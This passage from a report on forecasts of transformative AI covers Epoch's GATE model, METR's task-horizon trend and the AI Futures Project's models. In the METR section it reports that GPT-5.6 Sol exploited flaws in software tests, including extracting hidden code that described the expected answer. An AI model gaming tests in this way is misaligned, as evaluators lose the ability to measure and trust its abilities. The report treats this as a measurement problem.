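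GATE's milestone is broader than Davidson's because it covers every task people can do, including physical work. The model makes this milestone too easy to reach, because it treats disembodied AI as a perfect substitute for human labour and ignores the robots that a warehouse or building site would need. It also assumes that research is automated at the same pace as the rest of the economy, whereas Davidson's model automates research earlier. This assumption weakens the early feedback and delays the milestone.

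GATE gives no probability for 2036. Its default run falls close to that year, but Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts. The outputs can also be wrong because the program that searches for the best investment plan sometimes fails to find it.

### What delays it most

Erdil calls the training requirement the easiest input to change, and a high enough value can postpone automation indefinitely. He doubts that the requirement is much above 10⁴⁰ FLOP, because estimates of the computation evolution used to produce the human brain are not vastly higher than that. He acknowledges that evolution had advantages developers lack, including hundreds of millions of years and endless real-world data.

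Slower software progress has the same effect as a higher requirement. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency on language and vision tasks, and Erdil worries that some of this progress may not bring full automation any closer, just as better chess programs in the 1990s did not. Efficiency that triples every year adds 4.8 orders of magnitude over ten years. If only half of that counted toward full automation, the planner would have to get the other 2.4 from other sources.

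The results are also sensitive to the penalty for doing research in parallel, how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much the remaining human tasks hold back output once AI does the others, and adjustment costs. The adjustment costs are uncertain because nobody knows how much faster a company could build a chip factory or a power station if it spent twice as much. These physical limits should matter most in the final stage, when rising output is supposed to pay for more AI. Erdil notes that even the $100 billion in yearly revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2029 would be far too small to set off that feedback.

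Even with modest returns to research, the model projected enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Two decades from 2025 is 2045, so the result supports eventual automation more than automation by 2036. It also depends on the assumption that enough compute and innovation can automate every task.

Users can turn on a setting that makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation requires. Investors then revise their estimates as AI takes over more tasks. This uncertainty usually reduces early investment, though Erdil points out that investors might spend heavily at first to learn whether full automation is feasible. Another setting makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits spread to other companies, so research gets less money and automation comes later.

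An external reviewer recommended publishing the paper but objected that GATE keeps the relationship between human and AI work constant. AI that assists experienced staff today might supervise or replace them later, and automation might create new tasks that only people can do at first. The paper acknowledges that the model's list of tasks is fixed. New human tasks would delay full automation, while AI that became better at substituting for scarce human work would speed it up.

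The reviewer also wanted a clearer justification for the trade-off between training and running systems, since the largest systems usually cost the most to run. The reviewer then asked how the results would change if software progress turned out to be on the steep part of an S-shaped curve. The paper models progress as slowing when hardware and software approach their limits, so the answer depends on where those limits are.

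The reviewer's other main concern was GATE's use of a planner. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete, and the model's optional setting covers only the case in which companies spend too little on research. If companies expect the winner of a race to take most of the market, they might spend more than the planner would, and full automation could come sooner.

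## METR's task-horizon trend extended to 2036

Davidson's model and GATE both depend on a training requirement that nobody can observe. Task-horizon forecasts instead start from the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which METR can test, and assume that this length will keep growing at its past rate. If the trends METR has measured continue, by about 2030 agents will handle software tasks that take a person a working year. The trends don't show whether such agents would be transformative, which is harder to determine.

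### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The shortest 66, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person up to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

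Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean time of their successful attempts, or METR's estimate for the 21 tasks that nobody attempted. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so an agent that succeeds half the time may not be far behind them.

Each agent then tries each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. A logistic curve relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

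p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each agent.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives p = 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86, and an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of under five minutes. These last two figures are extrapolations from the curve, as the team had too few tasks to measure such high success rates confidently. Also, if one task in fifty is broken, no agent can score 99%.

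The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the horizons together.

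METR extended the trend and expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. It also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of problems from open-source software, and found a doubling time of only about 70 days. That may be too short, because the time estimates for the easier problems are probably for programmers who already know the code.

### Faster growth, and too few long tasks

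In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but growth looked much faster in recent years.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
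| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the top of the scale depends mostly on estimates.

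*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models of 2023 and 2024 were improving across that easier range, which probably exaggerates the acceleration in the trend.

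Part of the speed-up remains, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, already beyond the range where gains came easily. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of a little under four months. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even if the full reduction applies to Opus 4.5 and none of it to Sonnet, the doubling time is a little over four months.

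By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Its February progress report, METR (2026), called even the enlarged task suite nearly saturated. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of five to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that "extremely noisy" was a literal description of the estimate.

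METR's next estimate was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR regards measurements in that range as unstable.

Cheating then made the suite even harder to use. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR endorsed none of the figures.

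METR responded by building harder tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including one on rating conceptual arguments and a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated horizon plot that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that the models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

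### Doublings from 16 hours

The 16-hour reading is a convenient starting point for a simple extrapolation. About seven doublings would extend the horizon to 2,000 hours, or one work-year. About 14 would extend it to 125 work-years, the labor needed for a project that occupies 25 people for five years.

The table starts from April 2026, with an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, a fifth of 16 hours. The last column gives the longest constant doubling time at which the horizon would reach the required length by the end of 2036.

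| Starting horizon | Required length | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months | Slowest that meets 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 1 work-year | 7.0 | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 18 months |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 125 work-years | 13.9 | 2030 | 2034 | **2040** | 9 months |
| 3.2 hours (80% success) | 1 work-year | 9.3 | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 | 14 months |
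| 3.2 hours (80% success) | 125 work-years | 16.3 | 2031 | 2035 | **2042** | 8 months |

The trend misses the 2036 deadline only when the slowest growth rate is combined with the longest required horizon. Measurement error in the starting horizon doesn't change this, since any starting value from 8.5 to 55 hours leaves every entry on the same side of 2036. That interval spans fewer than three doublings, or 19 months at a seven-month doubling time.

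The doubling time matters far more. METR estimates a doubling time of about four months since 2023 and about seven months since 2019. A 12-month doubling time would require progress to slow, perhaps because computing power grows less quickly. Growth could also be faster than exponential, as the AI Futures Project's model allows, which would make every date earlier.

In the autumn, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to infer that the strongest available models could complete tasks that take humans 30 to 40 hours. This suggests no slowdown yet, since a horizon of 16 hours in April that doubles every seven months would reach 32 hours in November. But Todd did not measure horizons directly, and his estimate assumes that the old relationship between capability scores and horizons still holds.

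### How long is long enough?

Nobody knows what task horizon transformative AI requires, so none of these dates is a forecast of its arrival. Even for automating coding, Kokotajlo's guesses of the required horizon, one month and 100 years, are more than ten doublings apart. In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, Second Thoughts complained that readers had taken the original study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was five years away. It concluded that the study provides little evidence about such AI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

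The horizon an agent needs for a year-long project depends on whether the project can be divided into short ones. If someone can split the work into day-long pieces with clear tests, agents with a horizon of a few days could do most of it. The remaining work would be choosing the pieces and noticing when the plan has gone wrong, which a suite of self-contained tasks hardly tests. If the pieces depend on understanding that a person builds up over months, agents would need a very long horizon. The longest task in the original suite took 30 hours, so extending the trend to a work-year means extrapolating to tasks 67 times longer than any in the suite.

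### How far do the tasks resemble real jobs?

METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software work that a computer can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that such tasks are too contrived to support forecasts about the economy. It cites METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes the absence of other agents to cooperate or compete with, few limits on resources, and few tasks in which a mistake has serious consequences. Lee adds that at work the goal often changes along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

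METR's best reply comes from the original paper, in which Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, scarce resources and surroundings that change during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. If that is generally true, messiness means agents reach a given horizon later, but it doesn't slow the trend. However, even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, so we can't tell from them whether the same is true where success is a matter of judgement.

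In METR's November tests of judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily by reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so horizons in those fields could grow much faster than horizons for choosing a research direction. A trend measured on software tasks would then give dates that are too early for other cognitive work.

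Other fields may also start from a very different time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to more benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and computer use, though the data for many of them are less reliable. Kwa and colleagues say that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields.

Horizon estimates can also differ by a large factor depending on whose completion times are used. When METR gave agents problems from its own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might therefore replace only one to three hours of work by someone who knows the project. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a small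 and biased sample. If they were uniformly too slow or too fast, the forecast dates would shift but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length would change the doubling time too.

A different test measures what agents achieve for their cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent produce equal improvements. In a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, METR estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, the price of 22 hours of human labour at METR's assumed wage. Above each model's horizon, people were better value. The test covers only one task, and its human cost is very uncertain, but the task is open-ended research of the kind critics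 say the task-horizon tests lack.

### What happens inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' estimated success rates on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At these success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which agrees well with METR's trend.

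The 50% horizon is much shorter, however. A logistic curve through the two October figures puts it at about two hours, against Todd's 30 to 40 hours. Most of that gap could come from context, since dividing Todd's figure by METR's contractor-to-maintainer ratios gives roughly two to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

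The results are worse at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on internal work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for some ambiguous requests and broken tools. He notes that METR expected a gap between its contractors' times and real experts' times, but only of up to tenfold.

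Exponential growth soon makes up for even a large constant gap, and Naam himself points out that a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. Starting from a 16-minute horizon in October 2026, a horizon of one work-year is about 13 doublings away, and 125 work-years is about 20.

| Required length, from 16 minutes at 80% | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
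| 1 work-year | 2031 | 2034 | **2039** |
| 125 work-years | 2033 | **2038** | **2046** |

Half of these dates now fall after 2036. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply, and a rough calculation supports him. Fitting one curve to OpenAI's two success rates for March and another to its two for October gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. At that pace, models would not reach a horizon of one work-year at 80% success until the 2040s.

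That calculation extends both curves to tasks far shorter than the ones they are based on, so it is weak evidence for a date. It does show how the 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon barely moves. When instructions are vague or information is missing, agents fail at short tasks as well as long ones, and those failures hold down the 80% horizon until someone fixes their cause. An employer who can check the results quickly may not mind much, because an agent that succeeds half the time can try again. Reliability matters far more when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

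### What a probability would need

To turn these dates into a probability, a forecaster would need a distribution for the doubling time, including the chance that it changes, and another for the required length. The calculation also needs a starting horizon for real work, and the probability that AI with a long enough horizon on software would be transformative at all. Roughly,

P(by 2036) = P(a long software horizon is enough) × P(D × log₂(L/h) ≤ months left)

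where D is the doubling time, L the required length and h the present horizon. This leaves out the chance that AI becomes transformative by some route that doesn't need a long horizon.

Suppose, for illustration, that doubling times of four, seven and 12 months have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and that the required task length is equally likely to be one work-year or 125 work-years. A starting horizon of 16 hours then gives a 90% chance of reaching the required length by 2036, and a starting horizon of 16 minutes gives a 60% chance. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that a long software horizon is enough for transformative AI would put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 54% with the 16-hour start and 36% with the 16-minute start.

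With the same invented weights, the answer falls below 10% only if a long software horizon has less than about an 11% chance of being enough in the first case, or 17% in the second. METR's trend line can't be used to estimate that chance, which depends on how much of the world's work resembles the tasks METR can score.

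## The AI Futures Model: from task horizons to automated research

Extrapolating METR's trend leads to agents that can do very long software tasks. The AI Futures Project has built two models that extend this extrapolation to estimate when such agents would take over AI research. The first, from April 2025, predicted AI that outperforms a company's best programmers in 2027 or 2028. The second, from December 2025, gave a date three to five years later. By November 2026, the project was forecasting automated research in 2027.

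### The curve behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but its forecasters' medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

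The timelines model supporting the story forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the output of a coding staff 30 times the size of a company's, with every member as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times as fast. In the simpler of the model's two versions, the 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double the first time. Before counting any help from AI, the forecasters gave about 40% weight to a constant doubling time and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

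Doublings that shrink like this add up to a finite time, because 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon after t months is

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

and it becomes infinite at 45 months, around the end of 2028.

A computational physicist who examined the code pointed out that the horizon becomes infinite on that date whatever its starting value. On this curve, AI with a 15-minute horizon takes 37 months to reach a horizon of ten work-years, roughly what Lifland required. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay that by only eight months, compared with 13 years if the doubling time were constant. When a reader put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. That starting value is unrealistic, but the test shows how much the result depended on the 10% figure, which the forecasters had chosen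 without giving it a range. With 5% instead, the horizon reaches ten work-years 14 months later.

The central accelerating curve also no longer matched METR's past data once the model included the speed-up from AI's help with research. The physicist applied the speed-up formula to past years and found that it made AI progress in 2025 about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. In any case, METR's 11 data points couldn't determine the curve's shape. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

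The project preferred the model's other version, which first estimated when AI would match the best humans on a set of machine-learning problems, then added the time needed to close several further gaps in ability. The write-up included a curve fitted to past scores on those problems, but instead of this curve, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several points and paid the physicist a $500 bounty. They agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's typical runs, and dropped an argument for accelerating growth that the physicist had shown supported the opposite conclusion. A revised version gave the 10% figure a range and pushed back Lifland's date for a superhuman coder by about two years. But they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, and thought it better to include a best guess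 for each important factor than to leave it out. They also challenged others to produce a better model, which the physicist had already declined to do in the critique.

The criticism weakens a forecast for 2027 much more than one for 2036. The physicist drew six curves to show that many different trajectories fit the data, and most of them reached a superhuman coder within ten years. METR's plain exponential reached one in 2031 using the lower of the two forecasters' required horizons, and in 2035 using the higher.

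### Should the horizon ever become infinite?

The project bases its argument for a faster-than-exponential curve on what a horizon should mean. In the reading Kokotajlo considers natural, an employer should use the AI for tasks much shorter than its horizon and hire a person for tasks much longer than it. If AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, its horizon in this sense must become infinite at some finite date, which an exponential never does.

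METR, however, measures how often agents succeed rather than comparing them with people in this way, so even an excellent agent has a finite measured horizon if it fails more often on longer tasks. The argument also doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. The horizon could follow METR's exponential for another decade and then rise sharply after some breakthrough. Kokotajlo accepts that a sudden jump is possible, but thinks the probability that it has happened would still rise fairly smoothly over time because its date is uncertain.

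In December 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing the faster growth since 2024 to companies spending far more on reinforcement learning, though he considered it possible that the acceleration had started. Other benchmarks that nobody expects to accelerate had sped up too. On this explanation, progress should slow towards its older rate once reinforcement learning makes up most of training, because its share can't keep growing.

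### The December 2025 model in three stages

In the first stage of the new model, AI automates coding. The model ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar, so a slowdown in chips or hiring delays the trend and help from AI speeds it up. The user chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and the model converts it into a training requirement. In a 2026 comment on the AI Futures Project's site, Lifland put his central value for this horizon at 125 years and Kokotajlo's at one year. Compared with Kokotajlo, Lifland thinks an Automated Coder must be more reliable and do longer tasks, partly because the two count the time of many people working in parallel differently.

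Another input sets whether the effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon falls, stays the same or rises. It falls in both forecasters' central settings, but users can choose a plain exponential or a curve that slows.

In the model, an AI counts as an Automated Coder if a company that removed all its human coders and gave the AI 5% of its computing power would work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. As one reader objected, no company will face that choice in practice, so it would be hard to settle a dispute over whether the milestone had arrived. The project acknowledged this weakness and said the alternatives it had considered seemed worse.

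In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but computing power limits how many it can run. With better taste, the company gets more out of each one. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the company's best researcher.

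The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. The project calculates how long successive doublings of AI's contribution to research would take if only taste improved and computing power stayed fixed. These times depend on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's central inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so better taste can't sustain an acceleration by itself. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter, which can produce superintelligence within months. The *AI 2027* model had assumed that each doubling would take about 70% as long as the one before.

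The milestone closest to transformative AI, which the project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), falls in this last stage. A TED-AI matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Given three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. But the model simulates research on AI software, so it has to convert research skill into general ability, and the project describes that conversion as very rough.

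### Why the date moved by up to five years

With Lifland's central inputs, the old model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizon growth accelerated and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference from the January 2027 date into four parts.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
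| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates for horizon growth and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

The two-year delay has two causes. First, the old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI made software research twice as productive, algorithms improved twice as fast forever. The new model includes them, as Davidson's does, so the speedup fades over time.

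The old model also overestimated how much early AI would speed up research. It interpolated the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so if a superhuman coder would make research nine times as fast, an AI halfway there in orders of magnitude of effective compute would already make it three times as fast. The new model assumes much smaller gains before the superhuman coder. A bug in the old code accounts for about half of this second difference, and a more cautious formula in the new model accounts for the rest.

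Most of the five-year change in the forecast came from rebuilding the model. Only about seven months came from slower AI progress, as 80% horizons grew more slowly than Lifland had expected, and that figure leaves out the strong 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. The project deserves credit for rebuilding the model, but a forecast that moves five years mainly for that reason could well move again.

### Which inputs matter

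In April 2026 Lifland put his own values into Kokotajlo's version of the model to find out why their dates differed. Kokotajlo's inputs gave an Automated Coder in June 2028. Raising the present doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the date to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years then moved it to December 2029, within a month of the date from Lifland's full set of inputs.

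A requirement 125 times longer therefore adds only 14 months. It takes seven more doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. Like the old model, the new one is somewhat insensitive to the starting point and the requirement, because once doublings become easy enough, both matter much less than the shape of the curve.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo tested how the shape of task-horizon growth affects the forecast. His inputs gave an Automated Coder in 2029 with accelerating growth and in 2034 with exponential growth. Exponential growth at the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

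A rough calculation shows why the exponential runs differ so much. At the end of 2025 the best 80% horizon was about an hour, about 11 doublings short of a work-year. Reaching a work-year would take until 2029 at four months per doubling and until 2032 at seven, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Lifland's requirement of 125 years is 18 doublings away. It would be met in 2031 if each doubling takes four months, in mid-2036 if each takes seven, and at the end of 2040 if they average ten. So someone who rejects accelerating growth, keeps the long requirement and expects computing growth to slow can easily get a date in the early 2040s from much the same starting data.

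For the later stages, the most important input is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo set this at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. With the lower value, Kokotajlo's version takes 1.75 years instead of 1 to get from Automated Coder to superintelligence. That difference hardly affects whether superintelligence arrives by 2036 if coding is automated in 2028, but it could be decisive if coding is automated in 2035.

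### New anchors in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount.

In August the project added two ways of setting the training requirement without time horizons. The one it trusts most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, doubles at a steady rate:

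time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is the present uplift and U the uplift an Automated Coder would give. Kokotajlo guessed that u was 2 and U was 20, with a doubling time of five months. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Disagreement about the threshold, U, affects this method much less than it affects an exponential extrapolation of time horizons, because U can't plausibly vary by a factor of 100. The current value, u, is harder to estimate. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as a lower bound for u, based on an experiment by METR, and this moves the date to early 2030. If the doubling time is also a year instead of five months, the date is mid-2035. Even this very cautious pair of values gives a date before 2036, provided the growth continues.

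The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the forecasters extrapolate this trend to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just automated coding. The weakness is that revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and how much computing power it devotes to customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, since he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed. The anchors also use the same simulation of computing power, staff and research, so an error there would affect all three.

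The model also now includes the time needed to train a new system before a better algorithm is of any use, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The project compared events with its original story, *AI 2027*, and found that progress had gone at about 70% to 90% of the pace in the story. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### The November update

Three months later the project's forecasts moved much further, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and Lifland and colleagues derive their 1.7-fold speed-up from that share (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

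They used three extrapolations alongside the filtered model, which gave February 2027. Extending the trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. None of the three allows for AI further speeding up its own development, which would bring the dates forward. But all of them extend a short run of recent data, and the employees may overestimate the help they get.

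Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the central data as proprietary. METR's range is also wide: it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. At 1.3 times, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only 1.2-fold, which would be a much weaker reason to abandon the August forecast.

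The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam doubts all forecasts of this kind, but his evidence of short horizons inside OpenAI is mainly relevant to the time-horizon anchor. It doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, which covers a different company's overall rate of progress.

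### The probability for 2036

The last column below gives the estimated probability that an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2036. These estimates come from a smooth, long-tailed curve drawn through the published percentiles, and could be off by five percentage points or more.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Automated Coder by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
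| Model with Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | – | Late 2030 | 2062 | 70% |
| Lifland's overall view, December 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 | 60% |
| Lifland's overall view, August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 70% |
| Halstead's overall view, August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 80% |
| Kokotajlo's overall view, August 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Over 95% |

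With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a probability of nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 80%, mainly to account for unknown problems and the chance that unreliable or badly aligned AI would hold back automation.

The probabilities for TED-AI are lower. In January 2026, Lifland's overall median was January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy. That puts the model's median at about mid-2036 and its probability of TED-AI by the end of that year at just over 50%. Lifland's overall view implies about 55%. Kokotajlo had a median of December 2030 and gave a 6% chance that TED-AI would still not exist in 2050, which together suggest 75% to 80% by 2036. Removing the probability that each forecast gave to arrival by the end of 2026 lowers these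 figures by at most about three points.

The medians for TED-AI had moved earlier by August. A reader's comment on the update by Lifland and colleagues put Kokotajlo's median less than two and a half years away, and Lifland replied that the gap between the two of them had stayed about the same. If that gap was still four years, Lifland's median was around 2033. In November the forecasters gave probabilities of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028. If the most cautious forecaster also gave it a 50% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2036, assuming it had not arrived earlier, that forecaster's probability for TED-AI by 2036 would be about two-thirds.

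AI Futures Project records that in 2021 Lifland put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at a little more than 10%, and that by July 2022 he had raised it to about 20%, after AI did much better on mathematics and general-knowledge tests than he had predicted. Only his later increases were based on a detailed model.

The project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. METR's horizon data begin in 2019, so in December 2025 the rule supported extending the trend to about 2032. Runs that reach an Automated Coder after 2032 depend on a trend the forecasters trust less, which is a reason to put less confidence in the 2036 figures than in those for 2030. The August and November figures also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the forecasters are urging companies to do so.

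## Kwa's eight-parameter model and the evidence on research speed-up

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, and changing it alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle that parameter, so he built a model with eight parameters and no time horizons. His METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, gives the median date for 99% automation of AI research as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in others.

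### Two equations

The first equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve, and the second gives the share of AI research that AI can do:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × ln(C × S / E))

S is algorithmic efficiency and S′ is its rate of increase. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. C × S is the effective compute of the best AI, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1.

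Research feedback enters through f, because a larger automated share makes algorithms improve faster.

| Input | Kwa's value or range | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | Fivefold a year | How fast algorithms were improving at the start |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | How much research AI could already do |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times the effective compute |
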